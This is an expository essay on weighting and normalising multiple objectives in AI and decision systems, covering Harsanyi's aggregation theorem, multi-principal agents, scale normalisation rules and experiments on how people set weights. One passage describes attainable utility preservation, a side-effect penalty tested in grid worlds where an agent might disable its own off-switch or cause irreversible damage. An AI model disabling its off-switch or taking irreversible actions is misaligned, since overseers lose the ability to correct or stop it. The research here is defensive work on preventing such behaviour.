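Harsanyi replied that this was a dispute about words. He thought that if a planner ought to maximize a weighted sum of people's expected-utility functions, there was nothing to gain by refusing to call those functions measures of welfare. He called the refusal a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but with good reason. On this account, "wellbeing" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, much as Newton's use of "mass" did not determine which of two quantities in relativity the word referred to. Choosing the expected-utility scale would then make the existing concept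 more precise without replacing it with a different one. The defence would fail if wellbeing already had a definite scale. Greaves considers some candidates, such as counting the smallest possible steps in happiness, but doubts that their assumptions hold.

Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a formal reply that does not depend on the meaning of a word. They start with a utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total wellbeing, on whatever scale Sen likes. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Writing zi for person i's wellbeing, this requires functions such that, for two people,

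f(z1 + z2) = f1(z1) + f2(z2)

Here f turns total wellbeing into the planner's utility, and f1 and f2 turn each person's wellbeing into that person's weighted utility. Moving a little wellbeing from the first person to the second leaves the total, and therefore f, unchanged, so f1 must fall by exactly as much as f2 rises, whatever levels the two people start from. If the two levels can vary independently, f1 and f2 must therefore be straight lines with the same slope. Each person's expected utility is then a multiple of their wellbeing plus a constant, and the multiple and constant can differ between people. Any other planner who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must therefore add up wellbeing too, though perhaps with unequal weights.

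In the square-root example, each of the two people is indifferent between a sure wellbeing of 6.25 and a coin toss between 25 and 0. A utilitarian who thinks they are too cautious, and wants to choose the toss for them because it averages 12.5, has to reject Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin recognize that someone might reject Harsanyi's premises, but they treat this as a separate question from whether his theorem is relevant to utilitarianism. That seems right, although anyone who already shared Sen's doubts may well find the premises less obvious afterwards.

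In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark grants that John Broome and Mathias Risse, in a reply, identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think it supplies the missing ethical argument.

For a designer, the theorem supports adding only objective functions that already reflect attitudes to risk. A raw measurement, such as the number of parcels, may not reflect them.

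### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi assumes that the planner and everyone the planner serves agree on the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, studied what happens when they don't. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

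If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own estimates, so both prefer this plan. No robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum can carry it out. With a weight on Alice between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Above 2/3 Alice always gets all of it, and below 1/3 Bob does. At the boundaries the robot can break ties by colour, but Critch and Russell prove that this is not enough to match the plan.

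The robot has to change the weights after looking. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is on the Pareto front for Alice and Bob, each judging by their own beliefs, only if it chooses each action a to maximize

w1·P1(observations)·E1(a) + w2·P2(observations)·E2(a)

for some starting weights. Pi is the probability that person i's beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed, given its actions. Ei is the utility that person i would expect from the action, given those observations. If the robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the cake now scores 13.5 and splitting it scores 10. After two independent observations of this sort, Alice would have 81 times Bob's weight. When people share the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel out and the weights stay fixed, which gives Harsanyi's formula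 as a special case.

The weights shift to settle a bet, which the person who predicted badly loses. The shifts have little to do with how much anyone matters. It is not obvious that a system should help people bet against each other. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, Alice and Bob's expected utilities add up to 30 under the bet and 40 under an even split, so at most one of them can really gain. They both favour the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about that chance. Greaves mentions a relevant argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference.

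Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have already taken the disagreement into account. They suggest that sharing information first may be better, and note that such a contract works only if the loser keeps honouring it.

### Are there exchange rates between values?

An AI designer with several objectives is in some ways like a planner with several people to serve. Kinney (2025) uses this analogy in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* to argue for a weighted sum. One survey he cites lists eighteen measures of fairness, and there are infinitely many reasonable measures of accuracy. Kinney imagines a person for each measure who cares about nothing else. He argues that if all these people would be indifferent between two lotteries over the results, the overall evaluation should rank the lotteries equally. Harsanyi's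 theorem then implies that the overall value is a weighted sum of utility functions, one for each measure. These functions can be curved, so an extra point of accuracy may be worth less when accuracy is already high.

The obvious objection is that two lotteries can look equally good beforehand to each imaginary single-minded person, while only one of them risks a result that is terrible for somebody. Kinney accepts that this matters when the utilities belong to real people, because one person's gain can't make up for another's loss. But he replies that a low score doesn't wrong a measure of fairness. This is a reasonable answer about the imaginary people, but it is less reassuring about the defendants or patients whose treatment the measure records.

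Another difficulty is that Kinney's premise amounts to additive independence. Suppose a court has to choose between two untested programs that predict reoffending. The first has a 50% chance of being both accurate and fair, and a 50% chance of being neither. The second has a 50% chance of being accurate but unfair, and a 50% chance of being fair but inaccurate. The premise requires the court to be indifferent between them, since they are equally likely to be accurate and equally likely to be fair. But a court that has no use for an unfair program, however accurate, should prefer the first.

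Kinney acknowledges that measures can interact and says the sum could include utility functions that depend on several measures. The theorem would still hold, but it would rule out much less. If we allow any function of all the measures as a term, every overall evaluation is a weighted sum with one term.

Kinney leaves the values of the weights to moral and political deliberation rather than trying to derive them. He adds that the weights may also be needed to keep a measure with a wide range from dominating the others. So even in this argument from first principles, the weights are used both to express importance and to correct for scale.

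Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that some ethical objectives have no satisfactory exchange rate. His example is total and average wellbeing. A linear weighting that seems sensible for today's population could go badly wrong if technology allowed a much larger one. To see why, suppose we choose the weight on average wellbeing so that both terms are equal for 8 billion people:

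U = total + 8 billion × average

Eight billion people with a wellbeing of 10 each score 160 billion, with 80 billion from the total and 80 billion from the weighted average. If 800 billion people with a wellbeing of 0.5 each become possible, they score 404 billion, with 400 billion from the total and 4 billion from the weighted average. The second world scores much higher although its people are far worse off, and the average contributes only about one per cent of its score.

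Taken alone, this is an argument against a constant exchange rate. A designer could let the rate change with the size of the population. Eckersley's broader case rests on impossibility theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which apply to any complete and consistent ranking of populations. One of them can be told as a chain of comparisons:

- Start with a population A whose members all have excellent lives. Make them slightly happier and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't seem to make things worse.
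- Now level everyone out, at a wellbeing just above that of the people we added. If there are enough of them, the more equal population seems at least as good.
- Raise everyone's wellbeing slightly, but keep it very low. This population, Z, is surely better than the one before.

Each step seems acceptable, and together they make Z better than A. Yet most people think that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living. Any ranking has to give up one of these judgements. Some philosophers are willing to accept Z. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about which judgement to give up.

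He proposes leaving some comparisons open, so that a system can treat one outcome as neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. He also proves that escaping such a cycle requires leaving at least two comparisons open. If every step from A to Z holds, then Z is better than A by transitivity, so the last comparison can't be the only open one.

Kinney's argument can't rule this out, because Kinney assumes that the overall evaluation ranks every pair of lotteries. Aggregation can still be studied without that assumption. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) belongs to a line of work that extends Harsanyi's approach to people who each have several utility functions and rank one lottery above another only when all their functions agree.

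The harder problem is what a system should do when it can't compare two options. Eckersley suggests that it might do nothing, ask a human, look for a clearly better option or choose at random, and admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is itself a choice, and a human who answers enough of these questions consistently will reveal an exchange rate between the objectives.

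## How can scales be made comparable before priorities are set?

If every weight is a priority divided by a normaliser, wi = pi/si, the designer needs the normalisers before the priorities mean anything. Most proposals take si from the objective itself, by measuring how widely its values spread across the available options. With equal priorities, the robot's exchange rate is then the spread of the parcel count divided by the spread of the breakage count:

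k = s1/s2

Each way of measuring spread therefore sets a default price for a breakage.

### Dividing by the range

The simplest normaliser is the range:

si = max ui − min ui

If we also subtract the minimum, every objective runs from 0 to 1. For the robot, k = 200/4 = 50. Medium scores 300 − 50 = 250, while Fast and Careful both score 200.

When the objectives belong to different people, limiting everyone's ratings to the same range caps each person's influence but doesn't make it equal. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a system that models each person, uses the model to rate possible futures from 0 to 1, and maximizes the average rating. Hibbard concedes there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's ratings, but thinks a powerful system that couldn't combine them would make one person a dictator. He compares the limits of 0 and 1 to "one person,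 one vote". But someone whose ratings run from 0.4 to 0.6 has a fifth of the influence of someone who uses the whole scale, and someone who rates all futures the same has none.

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, then adds them with equal weights. This sets the scales that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet a certain set of conditions. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weaken those conditions and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened versions. One of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, makes the group's ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly remove the part of it that stops the group from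 considering how strongly people prefer one option to the other.

Some weakening is unavoidable if strength of preference is to count. We could say how strongly the traveller preferred Cardiff to Bangkok only by also considering Amsterdam. However, *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* points out that Dhillon and Mertens's result gives no formula for cases where some people have identical or exactly opposite preferences.

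Normalising also has practical benefits. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that normalising stops people from overshadowing others by reporting enormous utilities. It also describes the assumption as partly a "trick of the trade", because theorists can prove very little about how well a rule performs when utilities have no upper limit.

Unfortunately, the range depends on the extreme options, including ones that nobody would choose. Suppose an engineer adds a fourth policy, Reckless, which moves 410 parcels an hour and breaks 40 things. It beats Fast only if a breakage matters less than 10/36 ≈ 0.28 of a parcel. The range of the parcel count is now 210 and the range of the breakage count is 40, so k falls from 50 to 210/40 = 5.25. Fast then scores 379, Medium 294.75, and Careful and Reckless 200 each. Adding Reckless has made the robot switch from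 Medium to Fast, even though Reckless ties for the lowest score.

*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing in 1951 that adding or deleting inferior options affects sums of 0-to-1 utilities in this way.

### Measuring from the ideal point to the nadir

Engineers often measure the range only over the Pareto front. The ideal point lists the best value of each objective, and the nadir point lists the worst value that each objective takes on the front. The normaliser is the distance between them:

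si = |ideal value of i − nadir value of i|

This ignores any option that another option beats outright. If Reckless moved only 390 parcels, Fast would move more and break less, so Reckless would not be on the front. k would then stay at 50, whereas the plain range would give 200/40 = 5. But the Reckless policy that moves 410 parcels, ten more than Fast, is on the front, so it still lowers k to 5.25.

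Hirpa, Hare and colleagues (2016), in *A bi-objective optimization framework for three-dimensional road alignment design*, planned a one-kilometre road in California to minimize two costs, one for moving earth and one that depends on the road's length. They divided each cost by the difference between its ideal and nadir values so that the results would match the priorities a user enters. Across the solutions they found, the earthwork cost ranged from about 10,000 to 100,000 and the length cost from about 4,200 to 5,400. With those ranges and equal priorities, one unit of length cost would offset 90,000/1,200 = 75 units of earthwork cost.

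But Hirpa and colleagues saw that the most expensive earthworks hardly shortened the road, and concentrated on solutions with earthwork costs between 8,000 and 13,750. Over that narrower range, the same calculation gives a rate of about 5, so most of the original rate came from roads they had good reason to ignore.

### Using an average

Another approach measures the distance from an average option. Armstrong describes several versions in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which presents work he did with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. The version he finds most appealing is mean-to-maximum:

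si = max ui − mean ui

The mean is what a random policy would achieve, and the maximum is what the best policy would achieve. Armstrong sees the job of an agent with one objective as moving the world from the mean to the maximum, so this normaliser makes that distance the same for every objective. For the robot, k = (400 − 300)/(5/3) = 60.

The standard deviation uses every option's distance from the mean:

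si = √(average of (ui − mean ui)²)

For the robot, this gives k = 81.6/1.70 = 48, and Medium wins under both rules. With Reckless on the list, k is 7.3 under the mean-to-maximum rule and 5.1 under the standard deviation rule, so Fast wins under both.

An average also depends on how we count the options. Suppose the engineer lists Fast three times, under three names. The mean parcel count rises to 340 and the mean breakage count to 2.6, so mean-to-maximum gives k = 60/2.6 = 23 and the robot follows Fast. The range doesn't change, and the rate from the standard deviation falls only slightly, to 46. Duplicates are easy to spot among three policies, but what counts as one policy is much less clear when a system can act in millions of ways.

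Armstrong's main worry about the standard deviation is that irrelevant information can change it. Suppose an agent makes one choice, worth 0 or 1 on some objective, so the standard deviation over its two policies is 0.5. Now suppose the agent sees an irrelevant coin toss just before choosing. It has four policies, because it can choose separately for heads and tails, and their expected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The standard deviation drops to 0.35. If a second objective depends on a choice made before the toss, its standard deviation stays at 0.5, so the first objective's relative weight rises by 41 per cent. The coin toss doesn't change the range or the mean-to-maximum distance.

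The range has the best formal properties of the rules Armstrong compares, although he calls it simplistic. He doubts that the worst possible outcome should matter at all, and suspects that counting it would leave the agent open to extortion.

### The case for equal variance

The fullest defence of the standard deviation comes from philosophers interested in moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which moral theory is true might multiply each theory's assessment of an action by the probability that the theory is true, and add the results. The probabilities then serve as priorities, but the theories, like parcels and breakages, have no common unit. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that equally probable theories should have "equal say", and that giving them all the same variance (the square of the standard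 deviation) achieves this best.

They begin with cases where other rules go wrong. Suppose one theory rates nine options at 1 and one at 0, and another rates nine at 0 and one at 1. The theories are mirror images, so neither should have more say. But a rule that equalizes the distance from mean to maximum gives the first theory nine times the weight, because its distance is 0.1 and the second's is 0.9. Armstrong has defended this result, arguing that the first theory only rules out one option and leaves the choice among the rest to other theories. That seems reasonable if the aim is to help theories compromise, but the result is hard to call equal say.

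Their case against the range concerns Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, the utilitarian scale is 20 billion lives long, and saving the five of them covers 0.00000000025 of it. A lie covers the whole of the other theory's scale. After weighting by probability, the loss from lying is 0.01 and the gain is about 0.00000000025, so under the range method she should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolute rule were one in a hundred million.

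MacAskill and colleagues then offer two more general arguments. One starts from the fact that a theory which rates all options equally can't affect a decision. They therefore measure a theory's say by how far its ratings are from the nearest set of equal ratings. The robot's breakage scores are −4, −1 and 0, and the nearest equal scores are their mean, −1.67, three times over. The distance is

√(2.33² + 0.67² + 1.67²) = 2.94

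For parcels the distance is 141, and 141/2.94 is 48, the same rate that the standard deviation gave. In general the distance is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of options, and that number is the same for every objective. MacAskill and colleagues' proof omits the square root, but this doesn't affect the argument. The conclusion depends on using straight-line distance. If we measure distance by only the largest difference from the equal scores, the same argument supports the range. They acknowledge that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct.

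The other argument is based on how much the choice would improve, by a theory's own standards, if the theory's weight increased slightly. Suppose the theory rates option A above option B by a gap g, but B leads A by some margin in the weighted sum before the increase. A small extra weight p changes the choice if the margin is less than about p·g. If all small margins are equally likely, the chance of this is proportional to g. The improvement when it happens is also g, so the expected improvement is proportional to g². The average of g² over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so the expected improvement is the same for theories with equal variance. Counting only the chance of changing the choice would instead support equalizing the average gap between options.

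This second argument assumes that we know nothing about the other theories. That assumption suits a general rule for moral uncertainty better than a designer who has two known objectives and can see how they conflict. MacAskill and colleagues also consider the objection that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so a theory on which little is at stake should count for little. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

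### Exaggerated preferences

When people supply the objectives, they can also gain by misreporting them. Suppose someone values three options at 1, 0.5 and 0, but reports 1, 0 and 0 to help their favourite. Under range normalisation, the gap between the best two options doubles, because the range is still 1. Under variance normalisation, the gap grows by only 73 per cent, because the misreport also raises the standard deviation.

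Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, says that variance normalisation removes the incentive to exaggerate if everyone agrees on how probable the outcomes are. But he reports a warning from Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting theory, that this agreement is far from realistic and that variance normalisation encourages especially damaging strategic voting. At worst, range normalisation pushes people to rate everything 0 or 1, which turns it into approval voting, a fairly good method. Demski did not fully understand Quinn's reasoning, but came away thinking that range normalisation was probably better in practice. This is not a reason to prefer it for the warehouse robot, because no voter chooses what parcel count to report.

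### A random dictator as the baseline

The average policy may include a lot of options that no objective favours. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong replaces it with a "random dictator", who picks one objective at random and follows the best policy for it. If πj is the best policy for objective j and pj is the probability of picking it, the normaliser is

si = ui(πi) − Σ pj·ui(πj)

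For the robot, the dictator follows Fast half the time and Careful half the time, which averages 300 parcels and two breakages. So s1 = 400 − 300 = 100, s2 = 2 and k = 50. Adding duplicate options, or options that every objective ranks below another, makes no difference. With two objectives and equal probabilities, si is always half the distance from ideal to nadir, so the two methods give the same exchange rate.

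The random dictator is used only to set the scale, not to make the decision. Suppose each of ten objectives gives 1 to its own favourite option, 0.5 to the same compromise option, and 0 to everything else. A random dictator would never choose the compromise. But all ten normalisers are equal, so the compromise scores five times as much in the sum as any favourite.

This table gives the robot's exchange rate under each rule, with equal priorities:

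| Normaliser | Original three policies | With Reckless (410 parcels, 40 breakages) | With Reckless (390 parcels, 40 breakages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 50 | 5.25 | 5 |
| Ideal to nadir | 50 | 5.25 | 50 |
| Mean to maximum | 60 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Standard deviation | 48 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Random dictator | 50 | 5.25 | 50 |

Medium wins if the rate is 48 or more, and Fast wins otherwise. Armstrong says that every normalisation that respects the Pareto principle and isn't a dictatorship violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so a better measure of spread wouldn't remove the problem.

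The random dictator also has a fault of its own, in that it exaggerates differences in priority. If one objective has a probability of 0.9 and the other has 0.1, the dictator usually follows the first, which makes the first objective's normaliser small and its weight large, and that weight is then multiplied by 0.9. On scales that run from nadir to ideal, the weights are 0.9/0.1 = 9 and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, a ratio of 81 to 1 where the designer asked for 9 to 1. Armstrong calls this "the rich get richer", and finds that the obvious fixes make the weights jump in some cases. A group of similar objectives also gains extra weight, because each makes the dictator's choice better for the others on average.

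### Normalising once or every time

Another response to Reckless is to stop recalculating the scales whenever the options change. MacAskill and colleagues favour this, partly because recalculating them for each decision can lead to cycles. With only two options, each of these rules divides an objective by a fixed multiple of the gap between its values for those options, so objectives with equal priority count as equal votes. Suppose three such objectives give the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

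Normalising afresh for each decision also makes every decision equally important under every theory, even though telling a lie may be a minor matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian. MacAskill and colleagues would instead average the variance over all the decisions someone might face, using the probabilities that person would assign before having any evidence. A warehouse manager who had allowed for policies like Reckless in advance would not change the exchange rate when one appeared. But hardly anyone could calculate such an average. MacAskill and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, and that a practical procedure is a separate question, but a designer who has to enter a number still needs a procedure.

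Even if we normalise only once, the weights depend on when we do it. In Armstrong's example there are two objectives, u and v. Within the next day u will become either 0 or 1, and after that nothing can change it by more than a ten-billionth. v stays at 0 unless a person performs the same action every day for ten years, when it becomes 1. If we normalise by range today, both ranges are 1. If we wait two days, and the person has kept up the daily action, the range of v is still 1 but the range of u is about a ten-billionth. The weight on u is then about ten billion times larger, so the tiny changes still possible in u count for as much as the change in v that takes ten years of daily action.

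Armstrong therefore recommends normalising only once, at a chosen time. A critic replied that a method we will almost certainly regret using probably has something wrong with it. Armstrong thinks any rule based on differences in future expected value will have this problem, and that going back to some ideal moment in the past would still mean choosing a moment. The critic also objected that the range depends on what a person can do, so a system could infer different values from two people who differ only in ability.

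New information can also change the balance between normalised utilities, as a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* points out. Suppose we give equal weight to total and average wellbeing, and think there is a 1 per cent chance that the universe can support 1,000 times as many people as expected. If the stakes for total wellbeing are 1 in the small universe and 1,000 in the large one, the expected stakes are about 11, so we divide by 11. If we then learn that the universe is large, total wellbeing has 1,000/11 = 91 times the stakes of average wellbeing, but if we learn that it is small, total wellbeing has only one eleventh of them. Armstrong considered normalising separately for each possible size, but then total wellbeing would get less weight in a large universe than in a small one.

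Using an external standard would avoid some of these problems. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested scaling every theory so that one dollar has the same value in each. For the robot, the money values of parcels and breakages give k = 45 with or without Reckless. But a theory in which money has little value would get an enormous weight.

The commenter also noticed that repeatedly updating the scales creates a vicious circle. When a theory receives less money, an extra dollar does more good by its standards. Dividing by that larger amount of good lowers the theory's weight, so it receives even less. Setting the scales once, at an agreed point, would prevent this. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) justify a rule of this kind, which equalizes the value of a little extra income for people at the poverty line.

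### Scale and strength in a side-effect penalty

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses separate symbols for scale and importance. It presents attainable utility preservation, a method meant to stop an agent from doing irreversible damage when its designers have specified the wrong reward. The method penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other rewards. The designers don't need to know which of these rewards matter, and can even generate them at random.

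Let Qi(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could collect from situation s if it took action a first, with later rewards counting for less. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qi(s, ∅)

and the agent maximizes the adjusted reward

R(s, a) − λ·PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

Here R is the reward for the task. SCALE is needed because the size of the other rewards is arbitrary. Suppose the agent could earn 6 and 4 on two of them by waiting, and 5 and 4.5 after pushing a crate. The penalty is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and SCALE is 10, so pushing the crate subtracts 0.15λ from R. If we multiply both rewards by a hundred, the penalty and SCALE grow by the same factor, so the amount subtracted stays the same.

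The strength parameter λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be. It also has a concrete meaning in the experiments, which used small grid worlds where reaching the goal usually earned 1 and ended the run. The agent can collect no other rewards after that, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the adjusted reward is 1 − λ. With λ = 0.67, the setting that Turner and colleagues used, reaching the goal is still worth 0.33. With λ above 1, the agent never goes there. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

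With 30 random rewards, the version that could plan ahead got the best outcome in all five test worlds. For example, it avoided trapping a crate in a corner and didn't disable its off-switch. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, later applied the method to much larger worlds with a single random reward. The agent still finished its task while avoiding many side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents the same formula, with λ fixed for each implementation.

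However, this does not fully separate scale from strength. Adding 1 to every step of the other rewards changes no preferences, but at the discount rate in the experiments it can add 250 to each Qi. The additions cancel in the penalty, which stays the same. SCALE at least doubles, so the agent becomes less cautious. Turner and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids this by using the penalty for some mild action as the scale.

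Neither choice of SCALE adjusts for the units of the task reward. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying R by a constant leaves the agent's behaviour the same only if the designer multiplies λ by that constant too. If reaching the goal earned 100 instead of 1, λ would have to rise from 0.67 to 67 to keep the agent equally cautious.

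## Do people choose weights that fit the scales?

On 0-to-1 scales, an objective's weight should shrink when its range does, as the parcel weight did when the manager withdrew Careful. Since the 1970s, psychologists and decision analysts have tested whether people adjust their stated weights this way. People usually adjust them much less than they should, and how much less depends on the question they are asked.

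### Three questions about the same weight

In a direct importance rating, people answer a question such as "If moving parcels has an importance of 100, how important is avoiding breakages?" They can do this without knowing which policies are available. Ward Edwards used a version of the question in SMART, a scoring method in which people give their least important objective 10 points and score the others by how many times as important they are.

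In swing weighting, a manager compares improvements to a bad option: "Imagine a robot that moves 200 parcels and breaks four things. Would you rather raise it to 400 parcels or cut it to no breakages? If the improvement you chose is worth 100 points, how many is the other worth?" If the manager would give up 45 parcels to avoid one breakage, avoiding all four is worth 180 parcels. The manager should therefore choose the 200 extra parcels and give the breakages 90 points. Dividing each score by the total of 190 gives the correct weights, 0.526 for parcels and 0.474 for breakages.

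A trade-off question asks for the number that makes two options equally good, such as "How many parcels would a robot with four breakages have to move to be as good as one that moves 200 and breaks nothing?" The same manager should say 380. The extra 180 parcels make up for four breakages, so the exchange rate is 45 parcels per breakage, whatever scales the designer uses.

Of the three questions, this one is closest to what a weighted sum requires, but it isn't easy to answer. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe such questions as often hard to understand and seldom realistic. Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) identifies 12 important mistakes that people frequently make with them.

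### Measuring the adjustment

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested how far people adjust their weights when a range changes. Their range sensitivity index compares the change someone makes with the change that the revision formula requires. It uses odds, meaning an objective's weight divided by the total weight of the others:

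index = (stated new odds − old odds) / (correct new odds − old odds)

An index of 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. A negative index means that the person moved the weight the wrong way.

When the manager withdrew Careful, the weight on parcels should have fallen from 0.526 to 0.426, which lowers the odds from 1.11 to 0.74. If a designer lowers the weight only to 0.48, the odds are 0.92 and the index is (0.92 − 1.11)/(0.74 − 1.11) = 0.51. The robot still follows Medium, as it does here for any index above 0.3, because Fast wins only if parcels have more than half the weight.

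### What the experiments found

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt taught SMART to 24 psychology undergraduates, who then used it to evaluate five flats and five sites for a liquefied natural gas plant, each on six attributes. Afterwards the students repeated both tasks with a different range for one attribute. Break-ins near the flats, for instance, ran from 0 to 20 a year in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. The students had instructions to take ranges into account, with a worked example.

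Four students couldn't follow the procedure. The other 20 supplied 40 revised weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and five didn't move. Only one of the 40 was correct. One student's weight on break-ins should have risen from 0.260 to 0.426, but the student gave 0.257.

Most of the required changes were smaller than that, usually under 20 per cent, so the ordinary inconsistency between two sets of weights from the same person could have hidden some real adjustment. The errors in the students' revised weights changed which option came out best in only three of the 40 cases.

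A second experiment made the change obvious. Another 69 students saw three cars described by their petrol mileage and how heavy they were. The cars got 30, 20 and 10 miles per gallon, and the experimenter had given mileage a weight of 2/3. In the scenario, someone then found a way to double every car's mileage, and the experimenter stretched the 0-to-100 mileage scale to fit. Because the range had doubled, mileage should now have four times the weight of the other attribute instead of twice, or 0.8 against 0.2.

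Of the 34 students who were asked whether the weights should change, 24 said no. Eight changed them in the right direction, and five of those were exactly right. The other 35 students read instructions implying that a change was necessary, and they did worse. Thirteen gave weights that didn't add up to 1, fourteen moved the weight on mileage the wrong way, and only seven moved it the right way. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspect that the wording confused them. Some may also have answered a different question, reasoning sensibly that mileage matters less once every car is economical.

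Later studies found the same tendency, with some exceptions. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews several of them. In 1991 Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron found no range sensitivity in five of six experiments. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills. People could not relate these scales to anything they already knew, so they had only the range they were shown to tell them what the numbers meant. William Goldstein found in 1990 that graduate students changed their weights when the range of rents for a set of flats changed, but he did not calculate whether they changed them enough.

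In von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments, the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. The mean would be just enough to keep the robot on Medium. The bias was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared all three kinds of question. Monat gives the index as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation is that people take ranges into account to the extent that the question makes them compare a difference on one attribute with a difference on another. Direct ratings don't require this comparison. But trade-off questions were biased toward the most important attribute, giving it more weight than the other two methods did, so a high index doesn't guarantee that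 the weights are right.

The word "importance" may be part of the trouble. Monat discusses a claim by other analysts that safety becomes unimportant in choosing a bridge design once every design far exceeds the safety standard. To an analyst, this only means that the remaining differences in safety are worth little. An engineer who has to write down a safety weight near zero may feel that they are stating something false, and may be reluctant to do it.

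### Choosing a car by its price

Monat accepts that a low index often leaves the decision unchanged. The danger comes when an objective has a heavy weight and the options barely differ on it. In his example, a buyer who cares mostly about price is choosing between three cars:

| | Weight | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.7 | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 0.1 | 26 | 23 | 22 |
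| Performance (0–10) | 0.1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0–10) | 0.1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The prices differ by about 1 per cent. If we rescale each attribute to run from 0 to 10 across these three cars and keep the weights, the Cavalier gets 7.0 and the Accord 3.0. On these scales $200 is worth seven times as much as the full difference in mileage, so a price difference of about $29 offsets a difference of four miles per gallon.

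To correct the weights, we need to know what range the buyer had in mind when giving price a weight of 0.7. Monat supposes that it was $12,000 to $20,000. The actual range is then a fortieth of the original one. After similar corrections to the other attributes, the weight on price should fall to 0.18. An index of 0.62, which was Fischer's result for swing weights, leaves it at 0.51, and the Cavalier still wins:

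| Scales and weights | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the three cars, original weights | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Range of the three cars, weights adjusted with an index of 0.62 | 4.94 | 3.47 | 5.07 |
| Range of the three cars, weights fully adjusted | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Buyer's own range, original weights | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The Accord scores higher than the Cavalier when the weight on price is below a half, which requires an index of about 0.63. That is the bottom of Fischer's range for trade-off questions, so a buyer who answered those questions would probably choose correctly, though sometimes by a small margin.

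### Fixed scales instead of adjusted weights

The last row of the table shows Monat's remedy, which he calls global scaling. The analyst asks the buyer to name an excellent price and a terrible one from experience, whether or not any available car costs that much, and uses them as the ends of the scale. With $12,000 at 10 and $20,000 at 0, the three prices score 4.875, 5 and 5.125. The buyer then gives ordinary importance ratings and never revises them. (Monat's own table uses slightly different weights and leaves two attributes on local scales, but it also puts the Accord first.)

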